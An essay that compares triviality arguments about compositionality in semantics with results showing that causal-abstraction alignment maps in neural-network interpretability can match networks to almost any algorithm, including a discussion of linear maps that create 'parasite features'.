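Comparing languages also requires shared structures. The rule that joins a noun phrase to a verb phrase in English may have no counterpart in a language with different categories. If no two languages shared a structure, strong supervenience would hold between them merely because there was nothing to compare. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports several attempts to find rules that are not specific to one language. David Lewis liked the idea of a single rule for all languages that treats the meaning of one part as a function and applies it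 to the meanings of the others. Paul Pietroski prefers a roughly uniform rule that conjoins the meanings of the parts.

### Testing the repairs

Westerståhl's repair of the toy language pairs each expression with its old meaning. In both L1 and L2, a now means ⟨a, 1⟩ and c means ⟨c, 2⟩. But ac means ⟨ac, 3⟩ in L1 and ⟨ac, 4⟩ in L2. The structure and the meanings of both parts are the same in the two languages, but the meaning of the whole differs, so the pairs violate strong supervenience.

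The pairs fail for the original toy language even if, as a defender might reply, L2 is not a possible human language and shouldn't be compared with L1. In the toy language, a and b both mean 1, ac means 3 and bc means 4. Swapping the spellings of a and b gives a second language. How people spell or pronounce a word is arbitrary, and compositionality is supposed to abstract from it, so the second language is possible if the first one is. In the second language a still means 1 and c still means 2, but ac means 4. The pairs therefore made the toy language count as compositional only by relying on its spelling.

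Zadrozny's functions pass. His construction gives each expression a table that also lists the results of combining it with other expressions. The two tables for a are:

In L1, μ(a) = {⟨a, 1⟩, ⟨μ(c), {⟨ac, 3⟩}⟩}

In L2, μ(a) = {⟨a, 1⟩, ⟨μ(c), {⟨ac, 4⟩}⟩}

The languages no longer agree about a, so their disagreement about ac is harmless. The same holds for any collection of languages. Suppose that s has the same table in L as s′ has in L′, and that t has the same table in L as t′ has in L′. Then

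μ_L(s.t) = μ_L(s)(μ_L(t)) = μ_L′(s′)(μ_L′(t′)) = μ_L′(s′.t′)

The outer equations are Zadrozny's condition that combining expressions means applying one table to another. The middle equation holds because the same function gives the same value for the same input. Application is the single G that the strong form requires, and it is also Lewis's universal rule. After this recoding, English and Crypto-English satisfy strong supervenience, and so would two languages whose sentences got their meanings at random.

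The bracketed lists of part meanings pass only because the operation that builds a list is the same in every language. The expression ac now means [1, 2] in both L1 and L2, so the difference between 3 and 4 is lost. The earlier Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry notes, about a similar construction, that compositionality does not rule out the words meaning tables and chairs.

Strong supervenience therefore constrains a theory only if something else has already fixed the meanings of the parts and the wholes. The lists discard what we knew about the wholes. Zadrozny's tables make the parts depend on the wholes, since we can find out whether a has the same table in L1 and L2 only by looking up what ac means in each. With real words we have other evidence, because we can ask a speaker which animals are dogs without first settling the meaning of every sentence about dogs.

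### Napoletano's objection

The main reason to believe that natural languages are compositional is that compositionality would help explain how people learn them. *Compositionality as weak supervenience* (Napoletano 2015) argues that Szabó's reading makes such explanations circular. If this is right, compositionality loses much of its importance, even if Szabó's reading best matches what theorists intuitively count as a compositional language.

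One version of the circle depends on the phrase "possible human language". Suppose we explain why a child can learn English by saying that all possible human languages, including English, share a single function from parts to wholes. But a possible human language is one that a child can learn, and Szabó excludes Crypto-English because no child could learn it in the ordinary way. We have then explained why English is learnable by saying that it is one of the learnable languages.

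The explanation may be less circular than this suggests. Suppose that every suitcase a certain porter can lift weighs less than fifty kilograms. This generalisation doesn't explain why he can lift a particular suitcase, but the suitcase's weight does. Similarly, children may be able to learn English because it uses a function that their minds are ready to use. The explanation is then a fact about English and about children. The fact that other learnable languages use the same function adds nothing to it, so Napoletano's objection stands on this point.

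Napoletano concludes that compositionality is weak supervenience, so each natural language may have its own function. Crypto-English then counts as compositional, and so does any language recoded with Westerståhl's pairs. Napoletano's reading therefore brings back much of the triviality that Szabó wanted to remove.

It is also doubtful that weak supervenience explains learning. A child who knows what "brown dog" and "brown cow" mean, and knows that some function gives the meaning of every such phrase, can't infer from this what "brown horse" means. The function could assign any meaning to a phrase the child hasn't met, unless its parts are synonyms of familiar ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Compositionality* lists other things that explanations of linguistic understanding rely on, including a finite vocabulary, fairly simple syntax and word meanings that mostly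 stay the same across contexts.

Weak supervenience is also not clearly necessary. A rule for working out the meaning of a sentence could use the words themselves as well as their meanings, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses this as a rival explanation of how we understand new sentences. Someone who used such a rule could understand endlessly many sentences of a language that fails the substitution test. Westerståhl's pairs would make that language compositional by counting each word as part of its own meaning, without changing how the speaker understands it.

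In *The Structure of Semantic Competence*, Del Pinal proposes a view that avoids the circle, although he does not offer it as a reply to Napoletano. He treats compositionality as an innate limit on the mental system that interprets language. The system can compute the meaning of a complex expression only from the meanings of its immediate parts and their structure. Children do not learn this limit, just as a part of the mind that cannot access information held elsewhere did not learn to do without it. Because the limit describes a mechanism, we can state it without first saying which languages are learnable.

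Del Pinal's limit also has testable consequences. He argues that most non-compositional alternatives predict stages of early language development that children never seem to go through. But the limit is weaker than Szabó's principle, because it restricts the information a rule may use without determining which rule the system uses to combine, for example, an adjective and a noun. Two languages could satisfy the limit and still combine the same meanings in different ways.

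### Covariation and explanation

Even strong supervenience is only a pattern of covariation. Two good thermometers in the same room always show the same temperature because both respond to the air, but neither reading explains the other.

Covariation can also run in both directions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a principle derived from a remark of Frege's, that the meaning of a word is determined by the meanings of all the expressions that contain it. This is compatible with compositionality as long as neither is a claim about what explains what. The usual arguments for compositionality do not establish the stronger principle that complex expressions mean what they do because of their parts. Westerståhl adds in *Questions about Compositionality* that communication seems to need both directions. The hearer has to get from a new sentence to a thought, and the speaker had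 to get from the thought to the sentence.

Philosophers who study supervenience distinguish it from explanatory relations. In *Semantic Supervenience*, Gasparri (2021) defends the view that facts about meaning supervene on other facts, and he lists grounding and ontological dependence among the stronger relations that philosophers hope to find between them. He writes that if supervenience failed, there would be no point in searching for any of these relations. An explanation in terms of parts is therefore refuted if supervenience fails. But supervenience can hold whether the parts produce the whole, the whole fixes how we describe the parts, or something else produces both.

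### Three ranges of comparison for networks

Szabó wrote about human languages, and this section extends his idea to networks by analogy. Let f_N(x) be the output of network N on input x, and let φ_N(x) be the list of values that a researcher's features take on x. The output supervenes on the features if equal feature values always go with equal outputs. The strength of this claim depends on where we look for counterexamples.

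The narrowest range is the set of inputs to one network. Supervenience over this range is weak supervenience, which is equivalent to the substitution test. If we read the features off the input, the test concerns only the functional claim. Any network that solves hierarchical equality then passes with the two comparisons as features, whatever happens inside it.

The range grows if we include interventions. For example, a network might have two groups of neurons, u and v, that both record whether the first pair matches, and a third group, w, that records whether the second pair does. The output depends on v and w, and u affects nothing later in the network. But u and v always agree on ordinary inputs, so the output supervenes on u and w, and u looks like part of the mechanism.

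When the network runs on (triangle, triangle, triangle, square), the first pair matches and the second does not, so the output is false. If we then change u to "no match", u and w both record "no match", but the output is still false because v hasn't changed. On the ordinary input (triangle, square, triangle, square), u and w have these same values, but the output is true. The same feature values now occur with different outputs, so supervenience fails. Interventions can separate values that always occur together on ordinary inputs, such as those of u and v.

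The widest range includes other networks, so the condition requires that f_N(x) = f_N′(x′) whenever φ_N(x) = φ_N′(x′). This is strong supervenience with networks in place of languages. We can build a counterpart to Crypto-English by taking a network that solves hierarchical equality and reversing its last step, so that it answers false wherever it used to answer true. Each network's output supervenes on the two comparisons, but no single function of the comparisons gives the outputs of both. Adding the weights of the last step to the base would restore agreement, just as adding the rule for combining meanings would reconcile English with Crypto-English. But if we add all the later weights and the whole state that they act on, the output follows by arithmetic in any network, so supervenience is uninformative.

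A researcher who makes the strong claim must therefore say which networks it covers. A natural choice is all the networks that one training procedure produces from different seeds, the numbers that set the random starting weights. We can specify an architecture, a dataset and a procedure without mentioning the features, so Napoletano's circle does not arise here, and in this respect the strong reading suits networks better than languages.

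Comparing networks trained from different random seeds may still add nothing. If every trained network gets every answer right, they all compute the same function, so features read off the input determine the output in all of them or in none. The supervenience claim becomes informative when we read the features from inside each network, using a method chosen in advance, and then intervene on them.

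Networks from different seeds also have no common numbering of their neurons, so we have to match the neurons before we can compare the networks. One matching might pair neurons that respond to the same inputs, while another pairs neurons that have the same effect on the output. The existence of both matchings is a weak result. To say that the networks share a mechanism, we need a single matching that preserves both the responses and the effects. Gasparri draws this distinction for possible worlds.

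The numbering also stays fixed when we compare checkpoints, which are copies of one network saved at different moments of its training. The same is true when we compare a network with a fine-tuned version of it, which has had further training on new data. These comparisons let us use Szabó's argument about language change. Suppose we freeze the later layers of a network and fine-tune the earlier ones. If the output on some input changes, the activations entering the frozen layers must have changed too. If every feature on the researcher's list still has its old value, the list leaves out something the output depends on.

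### Why the base has to be coarse

We could avoid leaving anything out by taking the whole hidden state as the base, meaning all the activations of a layer or all those at one position in a text. But if every input produces a different hidden state, the state passes the substitution test whatever the outputs are. Even a label that we assign to each input by tossing a coin supervenes on such a state.

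Language models appear to be in this situation. Most of them are transformers, which process a text as a sequence of short pieces called tokens and compute a list of activations for each. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou et al., 2025) proves that, under standard assumptions, a transformer almost surely gives different activations at the last token to any two different texts. For two given texts, the difference between the activations varies smoothly enough with the weights that, unless it is zero for all weights, it is zero only for a vanishingly small set of them. Some weights do make it nonzero, so randomly chosen starting weights have probability zero of falling in that set. Training by gradient descent, which adjusts the weights in small steps, does not move them into it.

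Nikolaou and colleagues also ran billions of comparisons on six language models without finding two texts that shared a state, and they give an algorithm that recovers the text from the activations. But the result concerns only exact equality. Two states can differ too little to noticeably affect what the model does next, so finding information in the state does not show that the model uses it.

Supervenience can fail when the base does not distinguish every input. There are 2^81 ways, or about 2.4 × 10^24, to assign true or false to the 81 inputs of hierarchical equality. The two comparisons sort the inputs into four classes, according to whether each pair matches. An assignment supervenes on the comparisons only if it gives the same answer throughout each class, and only 16 assignments do. A network therefore passes only if it computes one of those 16. If the base is instead an injective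 hidden state, or the two numbers from 1 to 9 that identify the pairs of shapes, all 2^81 assignments supervene on it.

Semanticists face a similar choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts a local principle, on which the meanings of the immediate parts fix the meaning of the whole, with a global one, on which the meanings of those parts' own parts can also matter. If "biblioklepts" and "book thieves" are synonyms, the local principle requires "Biblioklepts steal" and "Book thieves steal" to mean the same. The global principle rules out less because it has a finer base. It lets the two sentences differ in meaning, since only one contains the word "book".

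A coarse base is not enough, though. The output has only two values, which makes it a very coarse base, and every function supervenes on its own output. To avoid repeating Zadrozny's trick, the researcher has to define the features by something other than their effects, such as the inputs they respond to, and then check the effects separately.

A base made of only a few numbers can still be fine-grained. One direction in a layer's activations gives a single number for each input, but that number may have many decimal places and can be different for every input. The researcher therefore has to specify in advance how close two values must be to count as equal, and how much the outputs may differ when they are. Otherwise, a direction that takes the values 0.81 and 0.79 on two inputs passes the test for that pair whatever the outputs are, because the values differ.

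## Can any network be said to carry out any algorithm?

If every input leaves a network in a different hidden state, any assignment of outputs to inputs is a function of that state. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Denis Sutter and colleagues use this fact to prove that one can match almost any network to any algorithm that gives the same answers, and that the match holds even when researchers intervene on the network. Philosophers had earlier raised a similar objection to theories of computation, using ordinary physical objects instead of networks.

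### Rocks and automata

In an early theory, Hilary Putnam proposed in 1967 that a physical object carries out a computation as long as its states can be mapped to the computation's states so that the mapped states follow one another in the right order. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Atticus Geiger, Jacqueline Harding and Thomas Icard trace the triviality objection to Putnam himself, in 1988, and John Searle, in 1992. Both argued that this condition is trivial because almost any object meets it for almost any computation.

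A simple machine might alternate between two states, on and off. A rock warming in the sun passes through four different physical states in four minutes. If we label the rock's states on, off, on and off, the rock has carried out four steps of the machine's computation. Any other four labels would have worked. The argument works as long as the rock never returns to an earlier state, just as Westerståhl's pairs work as long as the expressions have different spellings.

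The labels cover only what the rock did. They don't determine what would have happened otherwise, as a machine's wiring does for a switch that nobody pressed. They also treat the whole rock as a single state without parts. David Chalmers replied in 1996 that a computation's state should be treated as a list of values. A system that carries out the computation must then have a separate part for each value, and the parts must affect one another in the way the values do. The four labels on the rock don't meet these requirements.

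### Causal abstraction and alignment maps

Geiger, Harding and Icard use the theory of causal abstraction to make Chalmers's condition precise. An algorithm, in this theory, is a set of variables with a rule for computing each one from earlier ones. Let τ translate states of the network into values of the algorithm's variables. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if, for every intervention i in some agreed class and its counterpart ω(i) on the algorithm,

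τ(network after i) = algorithm after ω(i)

Intervening on the network and then translating gives the same result as translating first and then intervening on the algorithm.

The strictest version gives each variable its own group of neurons. Geiger, Harding and Icard wrote a small network by hand in which two ReLU neurons compare the first two inputs and carry the variable B1 of the hierarchical equality circuit. Two other ReLU neurons carry B2.

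Training rarely gives each variable of the algorithm its own neurons, so researchers first re-describe the activations using an alignment map, φ. This is an invertible function that turns a layer's activations into an equally long list of new coordinates. They then assign each variable its own coordinates. To intervene on a variable, they apply φ to the activations, replace that variable's coordinates with their values on another input, and apply the inverse of φ to get back to activations.

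Suppose two neurons have activations (3, 1) on the base input and (0, 2) on the source input, and a variable depends on their sum. We take the sum and difference as new coordinates, which amounts to a 45-degree rotation apart from scale. The base has sum 4 and difference 2, and the source has sum 2. Replacing only the base's sum with the source's gives sum 2 and difference 2, which corresponds to activations (2, 0). Swapping either neuron alone would give (0, 1) or (3, 2), neither of which has both the source's sum and the base's difference.

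Geiger and colleagues introduced distributed alignment search, a method for finding such a map. The researcher decides how many coordinates each variable gets, picks base and source inputs, and works out what the algorithm would output after the swap. Gradient descent then adjusts φ until the network gives that output after the matching swap, while the network's weights stay fixed. The original method learned a rotation, but researchers had to search for the number of coordinates by hand. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) describes a version that also learns this number.

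Researchers then compute the interchange intervention accuracy on inputs not used in this training. According to *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), a perfect score for all variables indicates that every possible intervention has the same effect in the network and the algorithm. In practice, researchers test a sample of interventions and compare only final outputs. They do not separately check whether the coordinates assigned to B1 contain anything that deserves the label "same".

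A rotation found in this way produced the directions that perfectly matched the hierarchical equality circuit in a trained network. Geiger, Harding and Icard consider a rotation a modest translation and conclude that the network implements the circuit. They leave open which translations should count in general and give an example to show why this matters.

### A circuit in disguise

Their second circuit solves hierarchical equality with different internal variables:

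D1 = same(A1, A2)
D2 = same(same(A1, A2), same(A3, A4)), computed in one step from all four inputs
C = D2

D2 is already the answer, and the output just copies it. D1 has no effect on anything. Yet we can translate this circuit into the original one by setting B1 = D1 and B2 = same(D1, D2). The four possible cases confirm it:

| D1 | same(A3, A4) | D2 | same(D1, D2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | true | true |
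| true | false | false | false |
| false | true | false | true |
| false | false | true | false |

The last column agrees with same(A3, A4) in every row, so the new variable is B2 from the original circuit. The translation is also invertible, since D2 = same(B1, B2). The output C equals D2, so C = same(B1, B2), as it should.

The two circuits respond differently to interventions. On the input (triangle, triangle, triangle, square), D1 is true and D2 is false, so the output is false. In the original circuit, changing B1 to false turns the output true. In the second circuit, changing D1 to false does nothing to the output. To imitate the original intervention, we have to translate the values into B1 = true and B2 = false, change B1 to false, and translate back. This gives D1 = false and D2 = same(false, false) = true. The output is now true, but only because the translation overwrote D2, where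 the answer was stored.

The intervention looks even odder as a change to the circuit's rules. To set B1 to true for all inputs, we must fix D1 at true and replace the rule for D2 with same(A3, A4). To set B1 to false, D2 must instead be true exactly when A3 and A4 differ. If we have already set B2, the rule for D2 must become a constant. So changing one variable of the original circuit means rewriting two rules of the second, and how we rewrite them depends on which other interventions are in force.

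Most people would deny that the second circuit compares the pairs and then compares the results, but it passes every interchange intervention if we allow this translation.

### The theorem

Sutter and colleagues show that a translation of this sort is available in nearly every case. Their Theorem 1 concerns an algorithm and a network for the same task, and any invertible alignment map is allowed in each hidden layer. At the two ends there is no freedom. The map leaves the inputs as they are, and the network's answer is whichever output it makes most probable. The interventions may use only values that the network reaches on some input, possibly after other interventions of the same kind. Under five assumptions, the algorithm is then a causal abstraction of the network:

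1. One could list the possible inputs one after another, as one can with texts or digital images.
2. Different inputs produce different activations in every layer.
3. For every layer and every possible answer, some setting of that layer's activations makes the network give that answer without a tie.
4. The network has room for the algorithm, with a separate neuron for each variable, in the order in which the algorithm computes them, and at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
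5. The network gives the right answer on every input.

We can illustrate the proof using hierarchical equality with three shapes, which has 81 inputs. Suppose a hidden layer has three neurons, and B1 and B2 both belong to it. By assumption 2, each input puts the layer in a different state, so we can number the states from 1 to 81.

- Let φ describe state n by the list (n, n, n). The first number belongs to B1, the second to B2, and the third is spare. Each number identifies the input by itself, so a lookup table can recover B1 from the first number and B2 from the second.
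- Take state 2 as the base and state 55 as the source, and swap the coordinate of B1. The result is (55, 2, 2), a list that no input produces.
- Work out what the algorithm would output. If B1 is false on input 55 and B2 is false on input 2, the answer is true.
- Choose some activations from which the rest of the network answers "true", and let the inverse of φ send (55, 2, 2) to them. Do the same for every other mixed list, using different activations each time.

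We never run out of activations in the last step. Assumption 3 provides one setting that gives the answer "true" without a tie. Since the network is continuous, all settings within some small distance of it give the same answer, and there are uncountably many of them. The lists are only countable, because the inputs are. We can then extend φ to all remaining activations so that it is invertible everywhere.

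The spare number identifies the base input, which matters for algorithms whose last step uses the inputs again. It also carries information about earlier variables forward, so the same construction works in the next layer that contains a variable. In a layer without variables, φ can leave the activations unchanged.

The network contributes very little, since it only has to represent different inputs differently and be able to produce each answer. The comparisons take place in the lookup tables, which the person constructing φ fills in according to the algorithm. Sutter and colleagues describe their construction as a form of extreme overfitting and point out that the theorem does not guarantee that anyone could learn φ from limited data.

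Some of the assumptions may not hold. A ReLU layer can violate assumption 2 by losing information, although transformers with random weights almost surely do not. Assumption 3 can fail if a language model's vocabulary is so large that no activations make certain tokens the most probable, but this appears to be rare in practice. Strictly speaking, the small equality network violates assumption 1 because its inputs can be any real numbers between −0.5 and 0.5. The counting argument also treats activations as exact real numbers, but computers store only finitely many digits. These gaps matter less because alignment maps have not been hard to find in real networks.

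### What trained alignment maps can do

Sutter and colleagues therefore trained three kinds of alignment map. The simplest leaves the neurons unchanged and only chooses which of them to assign to each variable. The next is an orthogonal matrix, which can rotate and reflect the space of neuron activations. The most flexible is a RevNet, a non-linear neural network whose input can be recovered exactly from its output.

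The first test used hierarchical equality and a network with three hidden layers of sixteen neurons each. For the full circuit, rotations did well in the early layers and much worse in the third, as in the earlier work. RevNets were close to perfectly accurate in every layer, so the drop with rotations doesn't establish that the network finishes using B1 and B2 before the third layer. RevNets also reached more than 80 per cent accuracy on an untrained network with random weights, in the best of five runs.

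Sutter and colleagues also tested networks whose algorithm was known. The input was six objects in three pairs, and the correct answer was true if the middle pair matched and at least one of the outer pairs did too. One algorithm for this task checks whether the first and middle pairs both match and whether the middle and last pairs both match, then joins the two results with "or". A second algorithm checks whether the first or last pair matches, then joins that result to the middle pair's with "and". They trained a network so that swapping fixed groups of neurons in its second layer had the effects that the first algorithm predicts. In that layer, the first algorithm scored about 100 per cent with rotations and the second about 75 per cent, but with RevNets their scores were almost equal. They then trained a network on the second algorithm instead. With rotations, the algorithm that the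 network had learned again scored higher, and the other scored about 65 per cent. With RevNets, both had perfect scores.

This seems to be the strongest evidence in the paper. Both networks solved the task almost perfectly, so a defective network can't explain the result. The researchers knew which algorithm each network had been trained to follow, but with RevNets they found the other algorithm just as easily.

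The experiments on language models used the indirect object identification task. A text introduces two people, say Juana and Kristi, and ends with "Kristi gave it to". The model should continue with "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one internal variable, which records whether the names appear in the order ABAB or ABBA, and it uses this variable to pick the name. Sutter and colleagues tested the algorithm on the Pythia models, a family of language models published at several sizes with training checkpoints. They intervened in the middle layer and assigned half of the layer's coordinates to the variable.

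Of the four model sizes tested, only those with 160 million and 410 million parameters learned the task. The models with 31 million and 70 million did not, but RevNets still aligned the algorithm with them. With random weights, models of all four sizes reached an interchange intervention accuracy of 100 per cent, and the small models scored lower after training.

For the largest model, they also tracked each map's accuracy through training. A RevNet with eight layers is nearly perfect at every checkpoint, including the one before training, even though the model only begins to do the task at around step 3,000. RevNets with one or two layers reach perfect accuracy only later in training, and rotations come close only in the fully trained model. In this model, then, training reduced the complexity of the map required for a good alignment.

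The alignments were not completely reliable. Of five versions of the 410-million-parameter model trained from different seeds, one learned the task but had no good alignment even with a RevNet. Sutter and colleagues attributed this to poor training of the map. Alignments with the random models also failed when the test sentences contained names that were not in the map's training data.

### Perfect scores for models that fail the task

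The theorem cannot explain the 100 per cent figure, because it assumes that the network gets every answer right, and a random language model does not.

The proof uses Assumption 5 only for runs without an intervention. In these runs, applying φ and then its inverse changes nothing, so the network gives its ordinary answer, which must match the algorithm's. In the numbered example, these runs correspond to the lists (n, n, n). For a mixed list such as (55, 2, 2), the inverse of φ gives new activations that produce the desired answer, whether or not the network would have been right about input 55 or input 2.

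Interchange intervention accuracy counts only runs with a swap. A map can therefore score 100 per cent on a model that fails the task, because after every swap it supplies activations from which the model happens to give the right name. Under the definition of causal abstraction, the algorithm is not an abstraction of the random model, since the two disagree without an intervention. The experiment shows that a high score is not sufficient evidence that a network carries out an algorithm.

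Researchers could exclude the random models by also requiring correct answers without interventions. But this would not always narrow the match to one algorithm, because the networks in the six-object experiment meet the requirement and still match both algorithms.

### Were the maps hard to learn?

Geiger, Harding and Icard describe these experiments more reassuringly. They write that Sutter and colleagues found it "strikingly difficult" to identify the required interventions, and that even multi-layered reversible networks could not learn them. This is hard to reconcile with the near-perfect scores in most of the tests.

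On the hierarchical equality task, Sutter and colleagues tested the algorithm that stores only the first object's identity. Its accuracy stayed around 50 per cent with all three kinds of map. They investigate why in an appendix. When the RevNet was trained on 1,280,000 swaps, its accuracy on those same swaps did not exceed 55 per cent, but when it was trained on only 1,000, its accuracy on them exceeded 99 per cent. This suggests that a suitable map exists and that the RevNet was too small to represent it for a large set of inputs.

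They also checked whether the network had lost the first object's identity. In each of ten repetitions, no two of 1,280,000 inputs had the same hidden state, though some states were extremely close. In the third layer, the closest two states whose inputs agreed on both comparisons were about 0.0003 apart on average, while the closest two whose inputs disagreed on a comparison were about 0.015 apart. The network had nearly merged inputs that the task did not require it to distinguish, and a map that recovers the first object has to separate them again.

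So the maps were hard to learn for an algorithm that requires information the network has almost discarded. Sutter and colleagues learned them with little difficulty for the algorithms that need only the comparisons, even for one that the network had not been trained to use.

### Implementing and explaining

The two groups of researchers agree on the mathematics but disagree about how to respond to it. Sutter and colleagues argue that causal abstraction is vacuous without restrictions. A match between a network and an algorithm is informative only if the researcher assumes something about how networks encode information, for instance that they encode it along directions. Without such an assumption, there is no principled way to balance a map's accuracy against its complexity, a problem they call the non-linear representation dilemma.

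Geiger, Harding and Icard are inclined to accept the unrestricted notion as an account of implementing an algorithm. They hold that a causal explanation identifies what one could change to make a difference, and so what would have happened if that had been different. By this standard, a match under any translation is faultless, because it lets someone control the network through the algorithm's variables and change one variable while leaving the others as they were. They suggest reading the proof as a method for gaining this control.

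Whoever follows the recipe must already know what the algorithm would answer after each swap and which activations make the network give that answer. Someone who knows this can control the network by setting those activations directly, without using B1 and B2.

Geiger, Harding and Icard do not claim that every implementation explains something. If we only wanted to account for one network's behaviour on a fixed list of inputs, they find it hard to see what more than an implementation we could demand. But we normally see only a small sample of a system's behaviour and want to know what it will do on other inputs or after further training. They think an implementation explains a system's success to the extent that it helps us predict this, and it is unlikely to help if the parts it picks out are foreign to the way the system works. They would attribute the intuition that the second circuit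 does not "really" carry out the first one's algorithm to the algorithm being a poor explanation of the second circuit.

This division of labour creates a problem for claims about what networks represent. Geiger, Harding and Icard adopt Harding's criteria, which require that an internal state carry information about a property, that the system use this information for the task, and that the state be capable of misrepresenting the property. In the construction behind the theorem, the coordinate for B1 carries information about every property of the input, since it identifies the whole input. Swapping it changes the output, which looks like use, and a swap can set it to "same" when the shapes differ, which looks like misrepresentation. If implementing an algorithm were enough to represent what its variables stand for, a network would represent the variables of every algorithm that fits its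 outputs. Geiger, Harding and Icard acknowledge that lax mappings may allow too many claims about representation, and conclude that causal role alone is not enough when we want to predict what a system will do next.

### How far the parallel with language goes

In a footnote, Geiger, Harding and Icard remark that results like Theorem 1 resemble the triviality arguments about compositionality, and refer to Janssen and van Benthem. Theorem 1 is closer to the constructions of Westerståhl and Zadrozny, because Sutter and colleagues also recode the parts. Janssen changes the grammar, but Sutter and colleagues keep the algorithm, which corresponds to it. They also keep the outputs, which van Benthem does not. In the proof of Theorem 1, each variable's coordinate contains the whole input, much as each of Westerståhl's new meanings contains the word itself. In both cases we can recover the old values,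 and the recoding works because no two items get the same code.

Dever's complaint that the old meanings play no role in Zadrozny's construction also applies to the alignment map. The answer after a swap depends on an entry that someone wrote for that particular combination of base and source.

The parallel weakens when we replace a part. If we replace one word in a sentence, we usually get another sentence whose meaning speakers already know, and a theory has to respect their judgement. If we swap one coordinate of a hidden state, we may get a combination that no input produces. The network will give some answer from any activations we choose, but we don't know in advance which activations the combination should correspond to. The map determines this, so we can always choose a map that gives the right answer. Theorem 1 covers far more cases than the theorems about language because it includes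 interventions, but we have no independent evidence about these extra cases that could contradict it.

In another respect, Theorem 1 is weaker than Westerståhl's result, whose pairs work for every language and every assignment of meanings. Theorem 1 requires the hidden states to differ for different inputs, so its conclusion can fail for a network that discards information. If two inputs with different first objects produced exactly the same state, no alignment map, however complex, could recover the first object from it. In the equality network, two such states came within about 0.0003 of each other, which was close enough that a ten-layer RevNet could not recover the first object.

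## Does allowing only simple mappings rule out spurious decompositions?

An obvious fix is to allow only linear alignment maps, or only rotations, as most researchers who use causal abstraction already do. The map in the proof of Theorem 1 is a lookup table with a separate entry for every combination of base and source. A linear map can't store all these entries independently, because its values on as many linearly independent states as the layer has neurons determine its values on every other state. The restriction therefore excludes lookup tables, but it doesn't guarantee that the network uses the variables that the map finds.

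### The linear representation hypothesis

The usual justification for allowing only simple mappings is the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that networks encode information in linear subspaces of their activations, such as lines and planes. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* places this hypothesis between two rival views, one that gives single neurons a special status and one that allows information to lie along curves or in any other shape.

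The hypothesis fits how neurons work. A neuron's weighted sum measures how far the activations lie along one direction. A later neuron can therefore use a linear feature in one step, but needs more processing to use a curved one. Still, networks apply non-linear functions at every layer, so they need not encode everything linearly.

Good evidence for the hypothesis comes from the indirect object identification task, which uses sentences with two names. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) looked for a direction in GPT-2 Small, an early language model, that records which name comes first. They searched the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output. They trained one direction to control the model's answer, and calculated another as the change that would most shift the attention of the heads that copy the name. The two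 directions had a cosine similarity of 0.78, compared with 1 for identical directions and about 0.03 for unrelated ones. Swapping activations along the trained direction flipped 74.8 per cent of the answers.

There is also evidence against a strict version. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* cites work by Csordás and colleagues (2024), who trained recurrent networks, which process a sequence one item at a time, to repeat a list of tokens. The smallest networks stored the token at each position at a different scale, so no position had its own subspace that a rotation could isolate. Engels and colleagues found that language models arrange the days of the week and the months in circles. These are less of a problem because a circle lies in a plane, which a rotation can find if it gives the variable two coordinates.

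Researchers who allow only rotations will therefore miss variables like those in the onion, but allowing any invertible map lets them find whatever they look for.

One hypothesis in a 2025 benchmark for interpretability methods is that a model adding two-digit numbers has an internal variable for the carried one. Llama 3.1 8B, a language model from Meta, gets over 99 per cent of such sums right, but none of the rotations researchers trained could align it with the carry. Either the model has no such variable or it encodes the variable in a way that rotations miss. The natural next step is to try a slightly richer map.

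### How a linear map can create a feature

*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that such a map can create the variable it seems to find. The paper starts from the observation that a feature's value varies with the input and affects the output.

A discriminative direction is defined only by how it separates inputs. The states of inputs with some property lie beyond a threshold along it, and the states of all other inputs lie beyond the opposite threshold. A steering direction is defined only by its effect on the output, which changes from one value to another when a state is moved far enough one way or the other along it. An alignment map finds a parasite feature when it combines a discriminative direction with a steering direction that the network does not connect to it.

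Their example is grammatical agreement. "The man next to the counter" and "The woman next to the counter" both continue with "is", because the verb depends on whether the subject is singular or plural, not on its gender. We can add a neuron to a language model that gets this right, with an activation of −1 for masculine subjects and 1 for feminine ones. The neuron has no outgoing connections, so the model behaves exactly as before.

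Some illustrative numbers show how a map can exploit this neuron. Suppose the model already has a direction for grammatical number, on which singular subjects lie at −2 and plural ones at 2. We can write each state as a pair, with gender first and number second:

man: (−1, −2)
woman: (1, −2)

Now describe the same states with two new coordinates, u = gender and w = number − 2 × gender:

man: u = −1, w = 0
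woman: u = 1, w = −4

This map is linear, and it is invertible because number = w + 2u. If we run the model on the sentence about the man and replace only u with its value from the sentence about the woman, we get u = 1 and w = 0, which translates back to gender 1 and number 2. The model now continues with "are".

Changing the gender neuron alone would have had no effect. The intervention also changed number because it held w constant, and when gender rises, w can stay constant only if number rises too. Gender appears to control the verb only because the map connects them.

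### The theorem and its conditions

Sutter and colleagues prove that a suitable linear map exists under three assumptions:

1. The network has a steering direction for the output, with threshold δ_steer.
2. It has a discriminative direction for the input property, with threshold δ_disc.
3. The two directions are not parallel, and gap/spread > (max + δ_steer)/(2δ_disc).

Here *gap* is the smallest distance between any ordinary state and a steering threshold, *max* is the furthest any ordinary state lies from zero along the steering direction, and *spread* is the largest difference along the discriminative direction between two inputs of the same class.

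The map turns a difference along the discriminative direction into a push along the steering direction, scaled by a factor we choose (2 in the example). The inequality comes from two requirements on this factor. A swap between classes must push every state past the threshold, so the factor must exceed (max + δ_steer)/(2δ_disc). A swap within a class must not push any state past the threshold, so the factor must be less than gap/spread. If the steering threshold in the example is 0.5 and the gender values stay within 0.05 of −1 or 1, any factor between about 1.3 and 15 works.

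The proof also reaches its full conclusion only if the network already agrees with the algorithm on ordinary inputs, a condition the theorem does not state. In the gender example, if the base and the source are the same sentence about a woman, the swap changes nothing. The model then outputs "is" while the algorithm outputs "are", whichever alignment map is used. The map therefore reproduces the swaps between classes but not the whole algorithm.

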